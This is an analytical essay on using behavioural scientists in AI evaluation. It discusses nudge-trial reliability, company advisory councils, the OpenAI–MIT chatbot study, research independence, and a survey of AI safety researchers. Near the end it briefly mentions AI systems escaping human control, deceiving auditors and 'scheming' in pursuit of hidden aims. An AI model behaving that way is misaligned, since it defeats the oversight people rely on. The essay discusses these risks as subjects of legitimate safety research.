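The poor forecasts are weaker evidence against using behavioural scientists as evaluators. To forecast polarisation, a team has to anticipate elections, protests and the course of a virus. In a randomised trial testing whether a chatbot makes users more stubborn, such events affect both groups alike, so the researcher can measure the chatbot's effect without a good theory of society or a correct prediction of the result.

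DellaVigna and Linos could show how far journals had exaggerated the effects of nudges because government nudge units had run large trials, averaging over 180,000 people each, and kept even the unimpressive results. According to Nautilus, interventions by Britain's Nudge Unit, now the Behavioural Insights Team, raised tax payments and organ donation. Small gains like these are worthwhile when a government is already sending a letter to millions of people.

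The same research can therefore show that behavioural science predicts poorly but is good at finding out what works. The discipline may not deserve the credit for the latter, since randomised trials are also routine in medicine and in software companies.

### Which failings carry over to AI evaluation

Selective publication may also distort AI safety evaluation, but in the opposite direction. An academic who tests a nudge usually hopes for a large effect, whereas a company that tests its own chatbot for harm hopes to find none. If companies publish mainly the reassuring results, the literature will understate the danger. Small trials, such as Anthropic's laboratory study of eight people, would add to the false reassurance.

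Doubts about measures also apply to AI research. Many pandemic studies asked people whether they intended to get vaccinated rather than whether they did, and the experiments on flattering chatbots have the same weakness. Hackenburg and colleagues measured real donations, which shows that AI researchers can measure behaviour directly when it is easy to observe.

The narrow range of participants may be a bigger problem for AI than it was for the pandemic. Of the 747 articles in Ruggeri and colleagues' check, 291 involved the United States, and 24 countries appeared in only one article each. The month-long trial of warm and cold chatbots and the trial of health chatbots both recruited only UK adults. But companies release the same model in countries where people may have different ideas about confiding in a machine.

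IJzerman and colleagues' complaint about narrow materials also has a close equivalent in AI research. An AI researcher who tests one model can't be sure that her result applies to chatbots in general, just as a psychologist who uses one photograph of an angry face can't be sure that her result is about anger rather than that photograph.

Behavioural scientists have started to write rules for research that uses language models. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, July 2026) presents a checklist, agreed on by a large group, that is intended to make such research more transparent, reproducible and ethically accountable. Its co-authors include Michelle Vaccaro, who led the proposal for routine uplift studies; Steve Rathje, who led the political experiments on sycophancy; and Van Bavel and Robb Willer, who had also worked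 together on the 2020 review.

A checklist can help other researchers repeat a study if the model is still available, but it can't correct for a small sample or for using a questionnaire in place of a measure of behaviour. It also depends on journals to enforce it, and much AI evaluation is never submitted to a journal. Developers run many of the tests that matter most for safety, and they would have to adopt the checklist voluntarily or because a regulator required it.

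Another worry is that too many behavioural scientists are moving into AI at once. Traberg, Roozenbeek and van der Linden observe that AI increasingly dominates conferences, journals and funding calls, and that many academics have rebranded themselves as AI researchers. They understand why psychologists want to study such an important technology, but they are concerned that researchers are converging on the same methods and ways of framing questions, as well as the same subject.

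In 2020, researchers ran hundreds of online studies of health messages, mostly in rich Western countries, without finding especially strong effects. Ruggeri and colleagues describe a "streetlight effect", in which researchers studied what was easy to reach instead of what mattered most. The AI equivalent would be hundreds of studies in which paid online participants talk to a popular chatbot for ten minutes. Because these studies would share blind spots, their agreement would be weaker evidence than it looked, and they would reveal little about people who have used a chatbot every night for a year.

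The calls for behavioural scientists in AI could add to this crowding, particularly if funders set aside money as Sacher and colleagues ask. Funders could reduce the risk by paying for slower studies and replications, which researchers have less reason to do on their own.

### What to ask behavioural scientists for

Suppose the developer of a companion chatbot is considering having it suggest, on some evenings, that the user ring a friend. Behavioural scientists could help with several parts of this decision, but the developer shouldn't trust their advice equally on every part.

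Behavioural scientists have the strongest claim to be trusted with designing the test. A scientist who knows the history of nudges would insist on recording whether people actually rang someone, and would plan for a small effect. Suppose 17.5% of users ring a friend on a given evening anyway. By the standard formula used earlier for uplift trials, the developer would need about 350 people per group to detect an improvement of 8.7 percentage points, the average in the journals, and about 12,000 per group to detect 1.4 points, the average in the government trials. Few universities could recruit that many people, but a company with millions of users easily could.

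Behavioural scientists are also a reasonable source of ideas about what to test. Van Bavel and his colleagues were better at naming the subjects that would matter in the pandemic, such as misinformation and trust, than at picking messages that worked. A developer could ask experts for ten suggestions and test them all instead of relying on the experts' favourite.

The developer should be much more sceptical if a scientist predicts the size of the effect, especially if the figure comes from published studies. It should be even more sceptical of a ten-year forecast of how chatbots will change loneliness across a country. Anyone who makes such a forecast should have to publish it beside a simple trend line, so that others can later check which was closer.

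Emergencies are the hardest case. If reports suggested that the chatbot was discouraging users in crisis from seeking help, the developer couldn't wait for evidence at level 7. A behavioural scientist could still give useful advice if she said plainly it was an educated guess and preferred steps that are easy to reverse, such as switching off a feature for a month while a trial runs. Assuring the public that the feature is harmless is hard to reverse, because users who rely on that assurance may be hurt before anyone corrects it.

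## Behavioural scientists inside AI companies and their independence

A trial with 12,000 people in each group needs an AI company's cooperation, which makes it hard for its scientists to be independent. AI companies hold the records of how people use their chatbots, have the money for long studies and are the only ones who can change the product. Outside researchers can recruit volunteers, as Kirk and colleagues did, but they can't see what happens to people who already talk to a commercial chatbot for hours a day. Researchers inside the company can see this, but their salaries and data come from an employer that might lose revenue if they recommended using its product less.

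An adviser who can see the company's data, publish without permission and delay a release is in a strong position even if the company pays her. Without those powers, she would have little influence even if she were unpaid and independent.

### Councils, clinicians and in-house institutes

OpenAI set up a council of outside experts in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the members advise the company, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. OpenAI lists six members, including psychologists, a former paediatrician and a computer scientist who studies mental health online. Ars Technica's report on the launch, *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*, also named Andrew Przybylski, a professor of human behaviour and technology. By June 2026 he was no longer on OpenAI's list, and OpenAI gave no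 reason there.

A separate group of clinicians tests ChatGPT's replies and helps shape its policies on sensitive conversations. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI counts a response as undesired if it falls short of "our desired behavior". So the drop in undesired responses it reported after working with these clinicians shows that ChatGPT moved closer to OpenAI's own standard, which the company adopted after clinicians helped write it.

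Anthropic relies more on its own employees. In March 2026 it launched the Anthropic Institute, which combines the team that stress-tests its models with two others that study how people use AI and how it affects the economy. Anthropic says the staff are engineers, economists and social scientists whose goal is to tell the world what the company is learning. The institute has about 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*, and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, leads it.

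Anthropic had already published research of this kind. In June 2025 its researchers used software to sort about 4.5 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, and reported that in 2.9% of them people wanted emotional support, advice or company. Only Anthropic could have produced that figure, and outsiders can't check it. The figure also doesn't show how the conversations affected anyone.

| Group | Who chooses the people | What they can see | Publication | Power over products |
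|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's council | OpenAI | Briefings on current work; OpenAI mentions no access to user data | OpenAI mentions no right to publish | Advice only |
| OpenAI's clinicians | OpenAI | ChatGPT's replies in the situations they test | OpenAI announces the results | They help shape replies and policies, but OpenAI decides |
| Anthropic Institute | Anthropic, their employer | The company's models and how people use them | Informing the public is a stated goal | Its stated role is to study and inform, not to approve releases |

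Google's best-known dispute over publication concerned AI ethics rather than psychology. In 2020 managers asked Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. She objected and left. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. Google DeepMind has since published social research that criticises how developers test AI, including work by Weidinger and colleagues. Its employees can therefore criticise the industry, but, as the Gebru case shows, they do so with their employer's permission.

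In content moderation, Meta has given an outside body binding power. Its Oversight Board, which the company pays for through a trust, can overrule it on whether a particular post stays up, but Meta doesn't have to follow the board's broader policy advice. OpenAI gave its council no comparable power and wrote that "We remain responsible for the decisions we make".

### The OpenAI and MIT study

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published the most detailed joint study so far. A new voice mode for ChatGPT prompted the study. OpenAI's safety researchers hadn't studied emotional attachment to the chatbot before, so they approached an MIT team with expertise in human-computer interaction.

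One half of the study was a randomised trial with seven authors from MIT and four from OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked). Participants had to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and earned $100 for finishing. Of the 2,539 who enrolled, 981 completed the trial, an average of 109 for each of the nine combinations.

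By the end of the study, participants were slightly less lonely on average but also socialised slightly less. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes. Participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it. This doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to use it heavily, and people who socialised less at the start tended to use it slightly more.

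Among people who used the chatbot for the same length of time, those with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those with text, though the advantage shrank with heavier use. But the version also affected how long people talked. They averaged 6.16 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.35 with text. If an engaging voice does harm by keeping people talking, adjusting for time removes some of that harm from the comparison, so a developer deciding whether to release the voice would also need the unadjusted difference.

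The final sample also leaves out more than 60% of the people who enrolled. For example, Fang and colleagues excluded anyone who missed three days in a row or barely used the chatbot. That makes sense for a study of regular use, but someone who stopped because the conversations upset them would not appear in the results. The researchers first measured dependence after a week of chatbot use, so they could also have missed an early rise.

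For the other half of *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to look for emotional content in more than 3 million real conversations. They followed a group of heavy users of the voice mode, about 6,000 of whom mostly spoke English. Most of these users rarely showed the signs the software looked for, such as affection towards the chatbot or requests for support. The top tenth showed them regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations, which an average across all users would have hidden.

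### What access allowed and what it limited

OpenAI could set up accounts with altered versions of its own product, which outside researchers would have had to imitate. It could also link survey answers to what the same people had said to the chatbot in voice mode. Phang and colleagues received 4,076 survey responses and could make this link for about 400 users. Those who called ChatGPT a friend also showed more emotional content in their conversations, which is some evidence that the software's measure of emotional content was valid.

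Privacy protections limited what the researchers could learn from ordinary users. Nobody read the conversations in the main analysis, and the software kept only its yes-or-no classifications. When a user's conversations grew more emotional over three months, the researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot had encouraged the change or something else, such as a divorce, had caused it. Participants in the trial had agreed to share their conversations, but OpenAI removed personal information before passing the conversations to MIT.

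These precautions were sensible, but the outsiders still worked with material the company had prepared. Phang and colleagues published the instructions for their classifiers, so other researchers can use the method on other conversations, but they can't rerun the analysis on the original ones. The two institutions also jointly wrote the public summary, OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), so readers didn't get a separate account from the university.

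Still, the company published a result that could hurt its business. Both teams reported that the heaviest users were doing worst, and both listed the lack of a comparison group among the study's weaknesses.

### What happened to the advice

Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation, that the safety researchers responded to the findings by suggesting that ChatGPT prompt people to take a break during very long sessions. But the researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team, and three employees told the newspaper that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI took up the idea only months later, after reports that some users had been severely affected.

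The colleagues' concern about sample size was reasonable. The top tenth of users in the trial was about 98 people, too few to estimate the effects of heavy use precisely. But a reminder to take a break is easy to add and remove, so it doesn't need strong evidence. OpenAI could have shown it to a random half of its heavy users and found out within weeks whether it helped. The researchers had the data and a reasonable proposal but lacked authority over the product.

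OpenAI's outside advisers have had more success in shaping details. Before forming the council, the company consulted some of its future members on parental controls. OpenAI says they helped it decide which controls to build first and how to notify parents when a teenager seems to be in distress, and that their comments made the messages more caring and respectful. This is the company's own account, but it is specific and plausible.

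The council faced a harder test over "adult mode", a plan to let ChatGPT write erotica. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the plan on the day the company introduced the council. In January 2026 the members unanimously opposed it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent and that children would get round the age checks. OpenAI had told them it intended to go ahead anyway.

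In March OpenAI indefinitely shelved its plan for an erotic ChatGPT. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) lists several reasons besides the council's advice. Engineers struggled to stop the model producing illegal material, the age checks misclassified roughly one user in ten, and some employees thought the project didn't fit the company's mission. Investors, whose objection may have been decisive, saw too little profit in the project to justify the potential damage to OpenAI's reputation.

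The advisers got the outcome they wanted, but it isn't clear that they caused it. Their warning may have strengthened the case of employees and investors who already had doubts. OpenAI also said it would do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, which is close to what behavioural scientists have been asking for. The company can still release the feature regardless of what the research finds.

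### Two earlier cases at Facebook

Social media companies faced the same problem a decade earlier. In 2014, Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published an experiment on whether emotions spread online. For a week in 2012, Facebook had hidden some of the positive or negative posts in the feeds of 689,003 people. Those who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts. The effect was so small that only a sample of that size could have detected it.

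Facebook hadn't asked the participants whether they wanted to take part. It relied on the general terms they had accepted when they joined. Cornell University's ethics board decided it didn't need to review the work, because the university's researchers had used results that Facebook collected. After a public outcry, the journal published an expression of concern about consent. The academics had given the study scientific standing, but no university body had checked how Facebook treated the participants.

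OpenAI and MIT avoided this mistake by getting an ethics board's approval for their trial and informed consent from participants. Phang and colleagues also argue that a company shouldn't run experiments on ordinary users' emotional wellbeing unless those users have opted in. Requiring users to opt in rules out the quickest way to test a feature such as adult mode, but the Facebook case shows why the delay is worthwhile.

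In research on the 2020 US election, Meta, then called Facebook, gave outside academics much stronger protection. The academics took no payment from the company, published their plans in advance and had final control over the content of the papers. Meta could object on privacy or legal grounds but couldn't block a result it disliked. Its employees still handled the raw data.

Michael Wagner, a communication researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, followed the project as an independent observer. In *Science* in 2023, he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but didn't think the arrangement, which he called "independence by permission", should be a model for others. Meta had decided that the project could happen, and its employees knew far more than the academics about what data existed, so the academics couldn't ask for data they didn't know about.

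Final say over the text of a paper doesn't protect researchers from changes the company makes to the product they are studying. In one of the experiments, the researchers replaced Facebook's usual feed with a chronological one and found no significant change in political polarisation. In 2024, Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, which changed the usual feed during the experiment, so the comparison group wasn't seeing Facebook as it normally worked.

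### Whether taking part does more good than harm

Critics think scientists who join these arrangements lend a company their reputation and get no power in return. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla's *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021) compared technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's. On this view, OpenAI's council helped the company look careful on the day its chief executive announced a product that the members would oppose. Outsiders who saw only the list of distinguished names could not have known that they disagreed.

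The defence of working inside AI companies is that insiders get things changed. The clinicians improved how ChatGPT responds to users in distress, at least by OpenAI's measure, and the council members influenced the messages that parents receive. If they had all refused, OpenAI would probably have written those messages without them. An outside critic who publishes an excellent paper on how chatbots should talk to suicidal teenagers may never know whether any developer read it.

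Both arguments fit the evidence, because they concern different kinds of decision. In the documented successes, scientists influenced how the company built something it already wanted to build. When they advised leaving something out, or encouraging people to use the product less, the company delayed or overruled them until other pressures arrived. These are a few cases from one company, and disagreements that scientists win quietly may never become public. Still, a scientist who joins a council like OpenAI's will probably improve products more often than she stops them.

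A company might also employ scientists who mainly make its research look more thorough. One way to check would be to look for a case where the company followed their advice even though it cost money. The closest case is OpenAI's decision to give up adult mode, but by then investors doubted that adult mode was worth much.

### Four remedies

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to adopt. Fang and colleagues name OpenAI as the employer of four authors, so a reader knows to look more closely at the reassuring result for voice. But knowing about a conflict of interest doesn't remove it, and a reader without the data can't do much with the warning. Disclosure would be more useful if it covered advice as well as money. If OpenAI had been required to publish its council's recommendations and its replies, users would have learned about the vote on adult mode from the company instead of a newspaper.

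A guarantee of publication guards against a company withholding bad results. Researchers can write it into a contract before they collect any data, as the academics did for the 2020 election studies. Publicly registering the study plan also helps, because others can then notice if a result never appears. The guarantee is less useful if the company chooses the research questions. For example, a team free to publish a study of ChatGPT's tone of voice still wouldn't learn what happens to people who use it all night.

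A legal right to company data would let outside researchers choose their own questions. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study risks, including harm to mental wellbeing. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding, and a national regulator decides whether they qualify. Companies can ask for changes to a request if sharing the data would expose trade secrets or create a security risk. Because the law was designed for platforms and search engines, a company could dispute whether it covers a chatbot.

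Legal access to records of use can't replace a trial. A researcher with access could have repeated Phang and colleagues' analysis of heavy users, but she would have had the same difficulty separating the chatbot's influence from everything else in their lives. She would still need OpenAI to make any altered versions of ChatGPT she wanted to give people. Conversations with chatbots are also more intimate than most social media posts, so access would need strict controls, perhaps through a secure system where researchers can analyse the text but not remove it.

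With independent funding, researchers don't have to worry that a critical finding will end their grants. British gambling companies used to fund research on gambling harm through voluntary donations. Since April 2025 they have had to pay a levy, and a public research agency distributes the part that goes to research. AI companies could pay into a similar fund. It would suit long-term studies of dependence on AI, which companies have little reason to sponsor. Researchers would still need access to the companies' data.

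| Remedy | Adult mode | The OpenAI and MIT study | The 2020 election studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The public would have learned of the council's objection earlier | Already in place for authors' employers | Could have revealed the changes to the feed, if it covered product changes |
| Guaranteed publication | Members could have published their reasons | Would have protected the findings if OpenAI had wanted to withhold them | Already in place |
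| Data access by law | Outsiders could have checked the error rate of the age checks | Others could have rerun the analysis of conversations | Academics would have depended less on Meta to learn what data existed |
| Independent funding | Little difference | Could have paid for a larger trial with a comparison group | Little difference, since the academics took no payment from Meta |

Legal access and independent funding work best together, and would most help scientists who want to find out whether a product is harmful. Scientists who want to change the product can still do so more directly from inside the company, where disclosing their advice would strengthen their position with few drawbacks.

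None of the four would have made OpenAI add the break reminder sooner. Someone would have needed the power to insist on it, either because the company had promised in advance to act on certain findings or because a regulator required it to. A company could make such a promise for a single feature, for example by agreeing to switch off a new voice if a trial showed that it increased dependence by more than a set amount. The scientists would have to agree on the amount before seeing the results, and the company would have to let someone else check the results.

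## How AI safety researchers and funders have responded

Non-profits, universities and government institutes also do AI safety research and, like companies, could employ behavioural scientists. Private donors pay for much of this research. If these researchers and donors want help from social scientists, it should show in what they study, whom they hire and what they fund.

### The case that few are needed

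Vael Gates, a computational cognitive scientist, spent several years asking what social scientists who worry about AI should do. Gates concluded in *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that most of them should do something other than social science. The effective altruism movement tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and many of its members consider advanced AI one of the greatest dangers.

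Gates thought people had read too much into the title of OpenAI's 2019 paper. The company seemed to want people with doctorates who had run many experiments on humans and could work with machine-learning researchers. That describes some cognitive scientists but few economists or anthropologists. Gates fitted the description and had run an experiment with thousands of participants, but found hardly any employers to apply to. OpenAI and a research organisation called Ought had been hiring around 2019, and in 2022 DeepMind was filling a single post. Gates guessed that zero to two such jobs came up each year. One DeepMind applicant reported that the early interviews covered neural networks and coding but not research on people.

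The work might also not appeal to the people qualified to do it. Gates had gone into psychology to find out how people think, but in experiments like the early debate trials, human volunteers play the part of a machine. The post recommends technical safety research for those who can do it, and otherwise governance, operations or recruiting others to the field. Perhaps five to 20 good people were already working on surveys of AI researchers and similar projects, and Gates doubted there was room for many more.

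Gates's favourite objection to the post was that it confuses the number of jobs with the need for the work, since a field can need experts whom nobody has budgeted for. Some replies made the same point. One was from someone who had worked with sociologists on AI projects for the UK government and found them extremely useful. Another guessed that AI safety could absorb 5,000 or more social scientists over 30 years. All these numbers, including Gates's, are personal impressions.

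Cost is another reason for safety researchers to hold back from human studies. A language model can simulate thousands of users overnight, and researchers can repeat the simulation on every new model. But somebody has to check that the simulated users behave like real ones. The simulated patients in the health-chatbot trial didn't, and only testing with real people could have shown that. Good simulation could reduce the number of human studies a field needs, but it can't replace all of them.

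Bo and colleagues offer a precedent from explainable AI, the attempt to build systems that give reasons for their decisions. Researchers developed these methods assuming that explanations would help people use the systems well, but later experiments found that explanations could lead people to rely too much on a system and make worse decisions.

The argument from future risks is harder to answer. Researchers who mainly fear that a later AI system will escape human control can't recruit people it has affected. They can still study parts of the problem today, such as whether a tired auditor notices one dangerous act in a long record of harmless ones. The 2019 debate experiments used people in place of AI systems that didn't exist yet. But no experiment on people will show whether a future system would try to deceive its auditor, so research on people can only supplement other work on that question.

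### What 93 researchers said

To test how widely the field shares these doubts, Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17. They recruited mainly from the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI (IASEAI), which attracts both technical and social researchers, and found others through social media and by searching for people who had written influential papers. Among those surveyed, 32 described themselves as primarily technical researchers and 26 as sociotechnical researchers, while 25 said they worked on governance and ten on philosophy or ethical theory.

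Survey respondents rated how often they did various kinds of human research and how far they would incorporate each kind in their work. In every discipline, the second rating was higher than the first for every kind of research. Respondents also preferred field studies, done where people actually use AI, to laboratory studies. They showed no significant preference between numerical data and interviews, which is surprising given the field's reputation for trusting only numbers.

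The difference between the two scores, which Bo and colleagues call a gap between aspiration and practice, is hard to interpret because of how the questions were worded. Answers to the first question ranged from "never" to "always". Answers to the second ranged from "definitely not" to "definitely", with a note inviting people to consider how useful the research would be. Subtracting one score from the other therefore compares a frequency with an opinion. Someone who runs a study with people every few years and thinks such studies are very useful would show a large gap without wanting to run more of them. Nobody asked respondents what they would give up for more human research, so they could also say yes to it without considering any trade-off.

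A better question asked them to rate specific methods for dealing with four risks, from 1 (not useful) to 5 (very useful). For the risk that programmers lose their skills by relying on AI, for example, the options included running automated benchmarks and testing company employees over time. The researchers subtracted each person's rating of the methods without people from their rating of the methods with people, then estimated how the difference varied:

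preference for human methods = 0.74 − 0.38*L* − 0.33*F* − 0.32*T*

Here *L* is 1 if the risk is relatively low and 0 if it is high, *F* is 1 if the harm lies in the future and 0 if it is already happening, and *T* is 1 for a technical researcher and 0 for a sociotechnical one. For a serious present harm, sociotechnical researchers rated human methods about three quarters of a point higher than the alternatives, while technical researchers rated them 0.42 points higher. If the two groups had the same preferences, a gap this large between them would appear by chance in about one in 60 surveys. Governance researchers fell between the two, 0.24 points below the sociotechnical group, though that difference could more easily be chance.

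The author calculated the following table from the formula, which assumes that the difference between the two groups is the same for every risk.

| Risk | Sociotechnical researchers | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions in courts, hospitals and hiring (high, present) | +0.74 | +0.42 |
| Human extinction (high, future) | +0.41 | +0.09 |
| Loss of programming skills (low, present) | +0.36 | +0.04 |
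| Loss of minority languages (low, future) | +0.03 | −0.29 |

Technical researchers come out as nearly indifferent rather than hostile on two of the four risks. On extinction, both groups seem somewhat influenced by the argument that the future has no subjects to study, but the options offered may explain part of the drop in enthusiasm. The two options that involved people were hiring expert red-teamers and interviewing teams that had deployed powerful systems. Neither tests how people behave, and respondents might have been more enthusiastic about an experiment on whether human overseers can catch a deceptive system.

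### Time, money and know-how

Bo and colleagues also asked what had hindered people from doing human research, on a scale converted to run from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). Lack of time had the highest average, at 2.6, followed by lack of funding at 2.3 and lack of participants at 1.8. Concern about whether human studies are robust or useful averaged only 1.2.

Technical and sociotechnical researchers both rated that last item 1.1. They differed much more over know-how. Technical researchers rated uncertainty about how to do the research at 1.9, against 0.87 for sociotechnical researchers, and the difficulty of complying with ethics rules at 1.6, against 0.67. This strengthens the case for hiring social scientists, because an experienced experimenter can remove both obstacles. The ratings aren't a perfect guide to people's motives, though. People who say they haven't had time often mean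 that something else seemed more important, and they may find that easier to say than that the research isn't worth doing.

One of the interviewees had planned a study of people using AI that drew on neuroscience and would have cost about $300,000, but had to abandon it after losing a major grant. Another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. On these figures, a laboratory could produce 300 computational papers for the price of that study.

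The comparison exaggerates the usual difference, because each figure is one person's estimate, neuroscience is expensive, and the $1,000 presumably leaves out salaries. The month-long ChatGPT trial by OpenAI and MIT paid 981 people $100 each for finishing, or about $98,000 before staff costs. One of the debate experiments needed only 68 judges. Still, benchmarks produce publications sooner, which matters to a young researcher who needs several to get a job. An interviewee described a colleague who was running a large human study and wanted to go back to benchmarks.

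Some supervisors discourage this work. One student's adviser cared only about improving benchmark scores and building human-level AI, so the student planned to study the human side while presenting the doctorate as ordinary AI research. A woman in a theoretical group avoided human studies because she expected colleagues to dismiss them as "woman" research. Other researchers disliked how messy data from people can be. One interviewee said "we try very hard to avoid humans", but admitted that some questions can only be answered by studying them.

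### Who answered

The sample probably overstates the field's interest in human research. People who attend a conference that mixes safety with ethics are likely to be open to other disciplines, and those who agreed to an interview about human research were even more likely to be interested in it. Only seven of the 93 worked in industry and two in government, although AI companies do much of the research that determines how developers test their models. Two thirds had a doctorate or were completing one, and more than nine in ten worked in North America or Europe.

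Bo and colleagues disclose at the end of the paper that they do human research themselves, and they would benefit if the field valued it more. Three of them also work on technical AI safety, so they have some familiarity with the technical side. They argue that, because the sample has too few sceptics, the true differences between disciplines are probably larger than the ones they found. That is plausible, but the shortage of sceptics also means they probably overstate their other main finding, a consensus that human research is valuable. Technical researchers were less keen on human research than sociotechnical ones, and the survey is better evidence of that difference than of how keen either group is.

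### Which evidence the field respects

The AI safety community developed largely outside the disciplines that study people. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) examined how the community produces knowledge and attracts members by looking at four activities: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and competitions with cash prizes. They argue that these activities reinforce each other. A student might join a university group, read the same few books as its other members, take a job at an AI company and then follow research on the community's forums.

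On the philosophy podcast *Overthink*, lead author Shazeda Ahmed said that the people her team came across had mostly studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. Degrees in these subjects seldom teach students to run experiments on people. Ahmed also said that researchers posted work on forums without peer review and quickly built on each other's ideas, because they regarded the problem as urgent.

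Research with human participants is at a disadvantage in such a community because it is slow. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, comparing three months in advanced AI to three years elsewhere. The fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and a study with people may need that long for ethics approval and recruitment alone. Someone who expects human-level AI within two years could reasonably decide that the results would arrive too late.

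Outsiders also have to earn the safety community's trust. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, concludes from Ahmed and colleagues' study that members rely heavily on trust and reputation and may come to think alike. A technical researcher told Bo and colleagues that the community was probably prejudiced against traditional academia, because much of the work it admires was done elsewhere. A psychology professor with many journal articles may therefore have less influence there than she expects.

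Safety researchers do respect some kinds of behavioural research. Forecasting, one of the four activities that Ahmed and colleagues examined, draws heavily on the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Two of Bo and colleagues' interviewees said that many in the field prefer uplift trials to other kinds of human study. Forecasting and uplift trials both produce numbers and are directly relevant to how soon AI might become dangerous.

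Interviews and ethnography meet more scepticism. One technical researcher suspected that qualitative evidence was easier to manipulate than numbers, while a sociotechnical researcher complained that colleagues obsessed with scale couldn't see what ten careful interviews could teach them. The sociotechnical researcher has a point, because numbers alone often can't explain a result. In the Boston biology trial, for example, researchers needed a record of what participants did to suggest why models had helped so little.

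Behavioural science can also help with research that involves no human participants. Transformer describes a paper on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. The paper raises the concern that safety researchers are repeating the mistakes of scientists who tried to teach language to apes some 50 years ago and were too ready to see what they hoped to see. Psychologists have long used safeguards against this, such as having people score behaviour without knowing which result the experimenter expects. A safety researcher could adopt these safeguards within a week, without needing ethics board approval or paying participants.

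Ahmed's account calls for some caution because her team began its research in 2022, before the UK government set up what became AISI, and her tone in the interview is critical. Transformer's article relies on a handful of interviews, and the publication's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also one of the largest donors in AI safety. Neither source was meant as a study of attitudes to social science. They suggest why technical researchers might be unenthusiastic about human studies, but they don't establish the cause.

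### Grants and jobs outside the companies

Bo and colleagues complain that funders describe their grants in technical terms, which puts social scientists off applying. They cite OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and AISI's Alignment Project, but the second is a poor example because it has funded work in cognitive science and economics. Counting how many of the Alignment Project's first 60 successful applications involve research with people would give better evidence of demand than the survey, because it would measure what funders pay for rather than what people say.

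AISI is also the best evidence that Gates's estimate of no more than two openings a year is out of date, because it would be hard to staff the institute's behavioural research with so few openings across the field. The Anthropic Institute, which is part of a company, also employs social scientists.

Gates may still be right about who gets the jobs. The AISI staff whose backgrounds are easiest to trace include a cognitive neuroscientist and a cognitive scientist, similar to the people Gates thought OpenAI had wanted in 2019. The institute's large experiments on persuasion and companionship also required people comfortable with both statistics and language models. Ethnographers have much less reason to think the job market has improved. Not every vacancy reflects independent demand, either. Sacher AI has advertised for a behavioural science lead, but the company appears to belong to the lead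 author of the open letter that calls for hiring such people.

Private donors are harder to assess. According to Transformer, Coefficient Giving alone has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to non-profits, universities and individuals working on the risks of advanced AI, but it is unclear how much of that went to human research. Two of Bo and colleagues' interviewees gave contrasting accounts, which are too little evidence to show where the money goes. One, who helps review grant applications, had seen encouraging signs that AI safety funders were becoming more open to sociotechnical work. The other had lost the grant for the $300,000 study.

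Fellowships might be the easiest place to make changes. Bo and colleagues say that existing AI safety fellowships train junior researchers well but share the field's narrow range of methods, and they suggest adding places for human research. Demand for these fellowships is high, and Transformer reports that applications to MATS, which pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years. Giving even a few places each year to people who want to run experiments or interviews would introduce them to technical colleagues at the start of their careers, when supervisors can most easily discourage them from such work.

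Donors could also remove a practical obstacle, the lack of access to ethics review. Universities have boards that check whether a study treats its participants properly, but many non-profits don't. A policy manager at one non-profit told Bo and colleagues that the organisation funds fellowships for university students so that the university's board can review their studies. This also partly separates the researcher from the organisation that would like a particular result.

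### When a study with people is only for show

If funders required every safety project to include research with people, many teams would have to do it with little time and no training. A developer could meet the requirement by paying 50 people to talk to a chatbot for ten minutes and asking whether they felt safe. The resulting paper would appear to rest on evidence from real users, but it would provide very little information about whether the chatbot was safe.

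Bo and colleagues call this "human-washing", which means including human participants superficially so that research appears to have a sound basis in evidence when it doesn't. They adapted the idea from earlier criticism of "participation washing" and "diversity washing" in machine-learning research. Some of their interviewees thought weak human studies were already common. One thought existing trials of people using AI were badly designed and poorly controlled, and another doubted that researchers measure trust in AI properly.

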